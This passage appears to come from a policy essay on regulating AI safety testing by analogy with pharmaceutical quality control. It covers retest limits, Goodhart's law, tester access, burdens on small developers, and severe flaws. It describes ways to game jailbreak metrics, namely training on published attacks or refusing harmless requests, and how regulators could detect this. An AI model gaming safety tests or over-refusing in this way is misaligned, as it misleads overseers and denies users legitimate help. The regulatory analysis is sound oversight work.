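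The buyer also has to limit retests. Suppose a model fails if any of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works. If one attack in 1,000 would work on the model, it has a 37% chance of passing. If the supplier can take the test three times with fresh attacks and submit the best result, the chance rises to 75% with no improvement to the model. Before each retest, the buyer should require an explanation of what has changed, and it should count the earlier failures.

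A minimum safety standard is also easy to mistake for an audit of a developer's safety process. Buying a filter late may make Developer B's product safe enough for a buyer who only needs that one product, but it gives a regulator little reason to trust the developer's next one.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. In a common paraphrase, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The generic drug association was worried about this kind of perverse incentive. A factory that must report its lot acceptance rate can improve it by accepting doubtful lots.

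An AI developer could reduce the number of jailbreaks testers find by training on last year's published attacks, refusing more harmless requests, or suspending testers' accounts after a few suspicious prompts. The regulator can counter the last two by also scoring responses to harmless requests and requiring that testers' accounts stay open. To detect training on published attacks, it can compare their success rate with that of secret ones. If the published attacks work on 2% of requests and the secret ones on 30%, the developer may have trained on the published set. The secret attacks may also just be better, so the regulator should try both sets on a model that predates the publication. If both work about 30% of the time on that model, training on the published attacks is the more likely explanation.

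Engineers who know that an auditor may read their test logs have a reason to write less, or to discuss problems only in person. The FDA keeps compliance inspectors off the teams that assess quality management, presumably so that factory staff will speak openly. An AI regulator could likewise keep compliance inspectors out of its random examinations, though it could hardly ignore evidence that people were in danger. It could also penalise missing records more heavily than records of flaws. That would encourage engineers to keep logs, but some discussions would still go unrecorded, so auditors should interview staff as well as read what they wrote.

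### Unequal access

Testers who can see a filter's verdicts, or switch the filter off, will find more flaws than testers who can use only the public product, so ranking developers by the number of flaws found would put those that grant this access at a disadvantage. The regulator should give testers the same basic access to every closed model and compare developers only on what testers find with that access. It can count findings from deeper access separately.

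The European code would help here because signatories must generally give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, any reasoning it writes before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is far better than a bounty agreement that lets the company block publication indefinitely. But the code makes an exception for models that count as similarly safe to one already assessed, and developers that have not signed it may offer less.

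### Small developers

The same test costs a small developer a much larger share of its budget, and keeping the records could cost more than the test. The European code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help, which is a reasonable concession on paperwork. Extending it to severe flaws would be a mistake, because a recipe for a pathogen is equally dangerous whether the developer has 30 employees or 3,000.

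The regulator's testing capacity is also limited. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 developers, but warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Testing three releases a year from each of ten developers, at 400 hours a release, would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time testers. Testing 300 developers at the same rate would take more than 200 testers, and the drafters were asking for only 100 staff in the AI Office's whole safety unit. The regulator therefore has to reserve the full test for the most capable models and run a short automated one on the rest. A small developer that releases one model every two years will never have a useful control chart, even with the full test, so the regulator would have to judge it by severe findings and its records.

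### Severe flaws that cannot wait

A severe flaw calls for immediate action on the model, whatever the cause. If a model is giving out instructions for making a nerve agent, nobody needs to understand the developer's test schedule before stopping it. The European code requires developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks are unacceptable, and the Commission can also order them to do so.

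Regulators should take the narrowest action that reliably stops the harm. Blocking one domain or suspending a feature may be enough. Withdrawing the model is justified when such measures aren't enough, or when nobody can tell in time whether they are. If every severe report led to withdrawal, developers would have a strong reason not to invite people to write such reports.

Before changing anything, the developer should save the model version, the filter settings and the relevant logs, because retraining the filter can destroy the evidence of why it failed. Saving them should take hours at most. The records can then be examined after the repair, and a quick repair should not exempt the developer from that examination.
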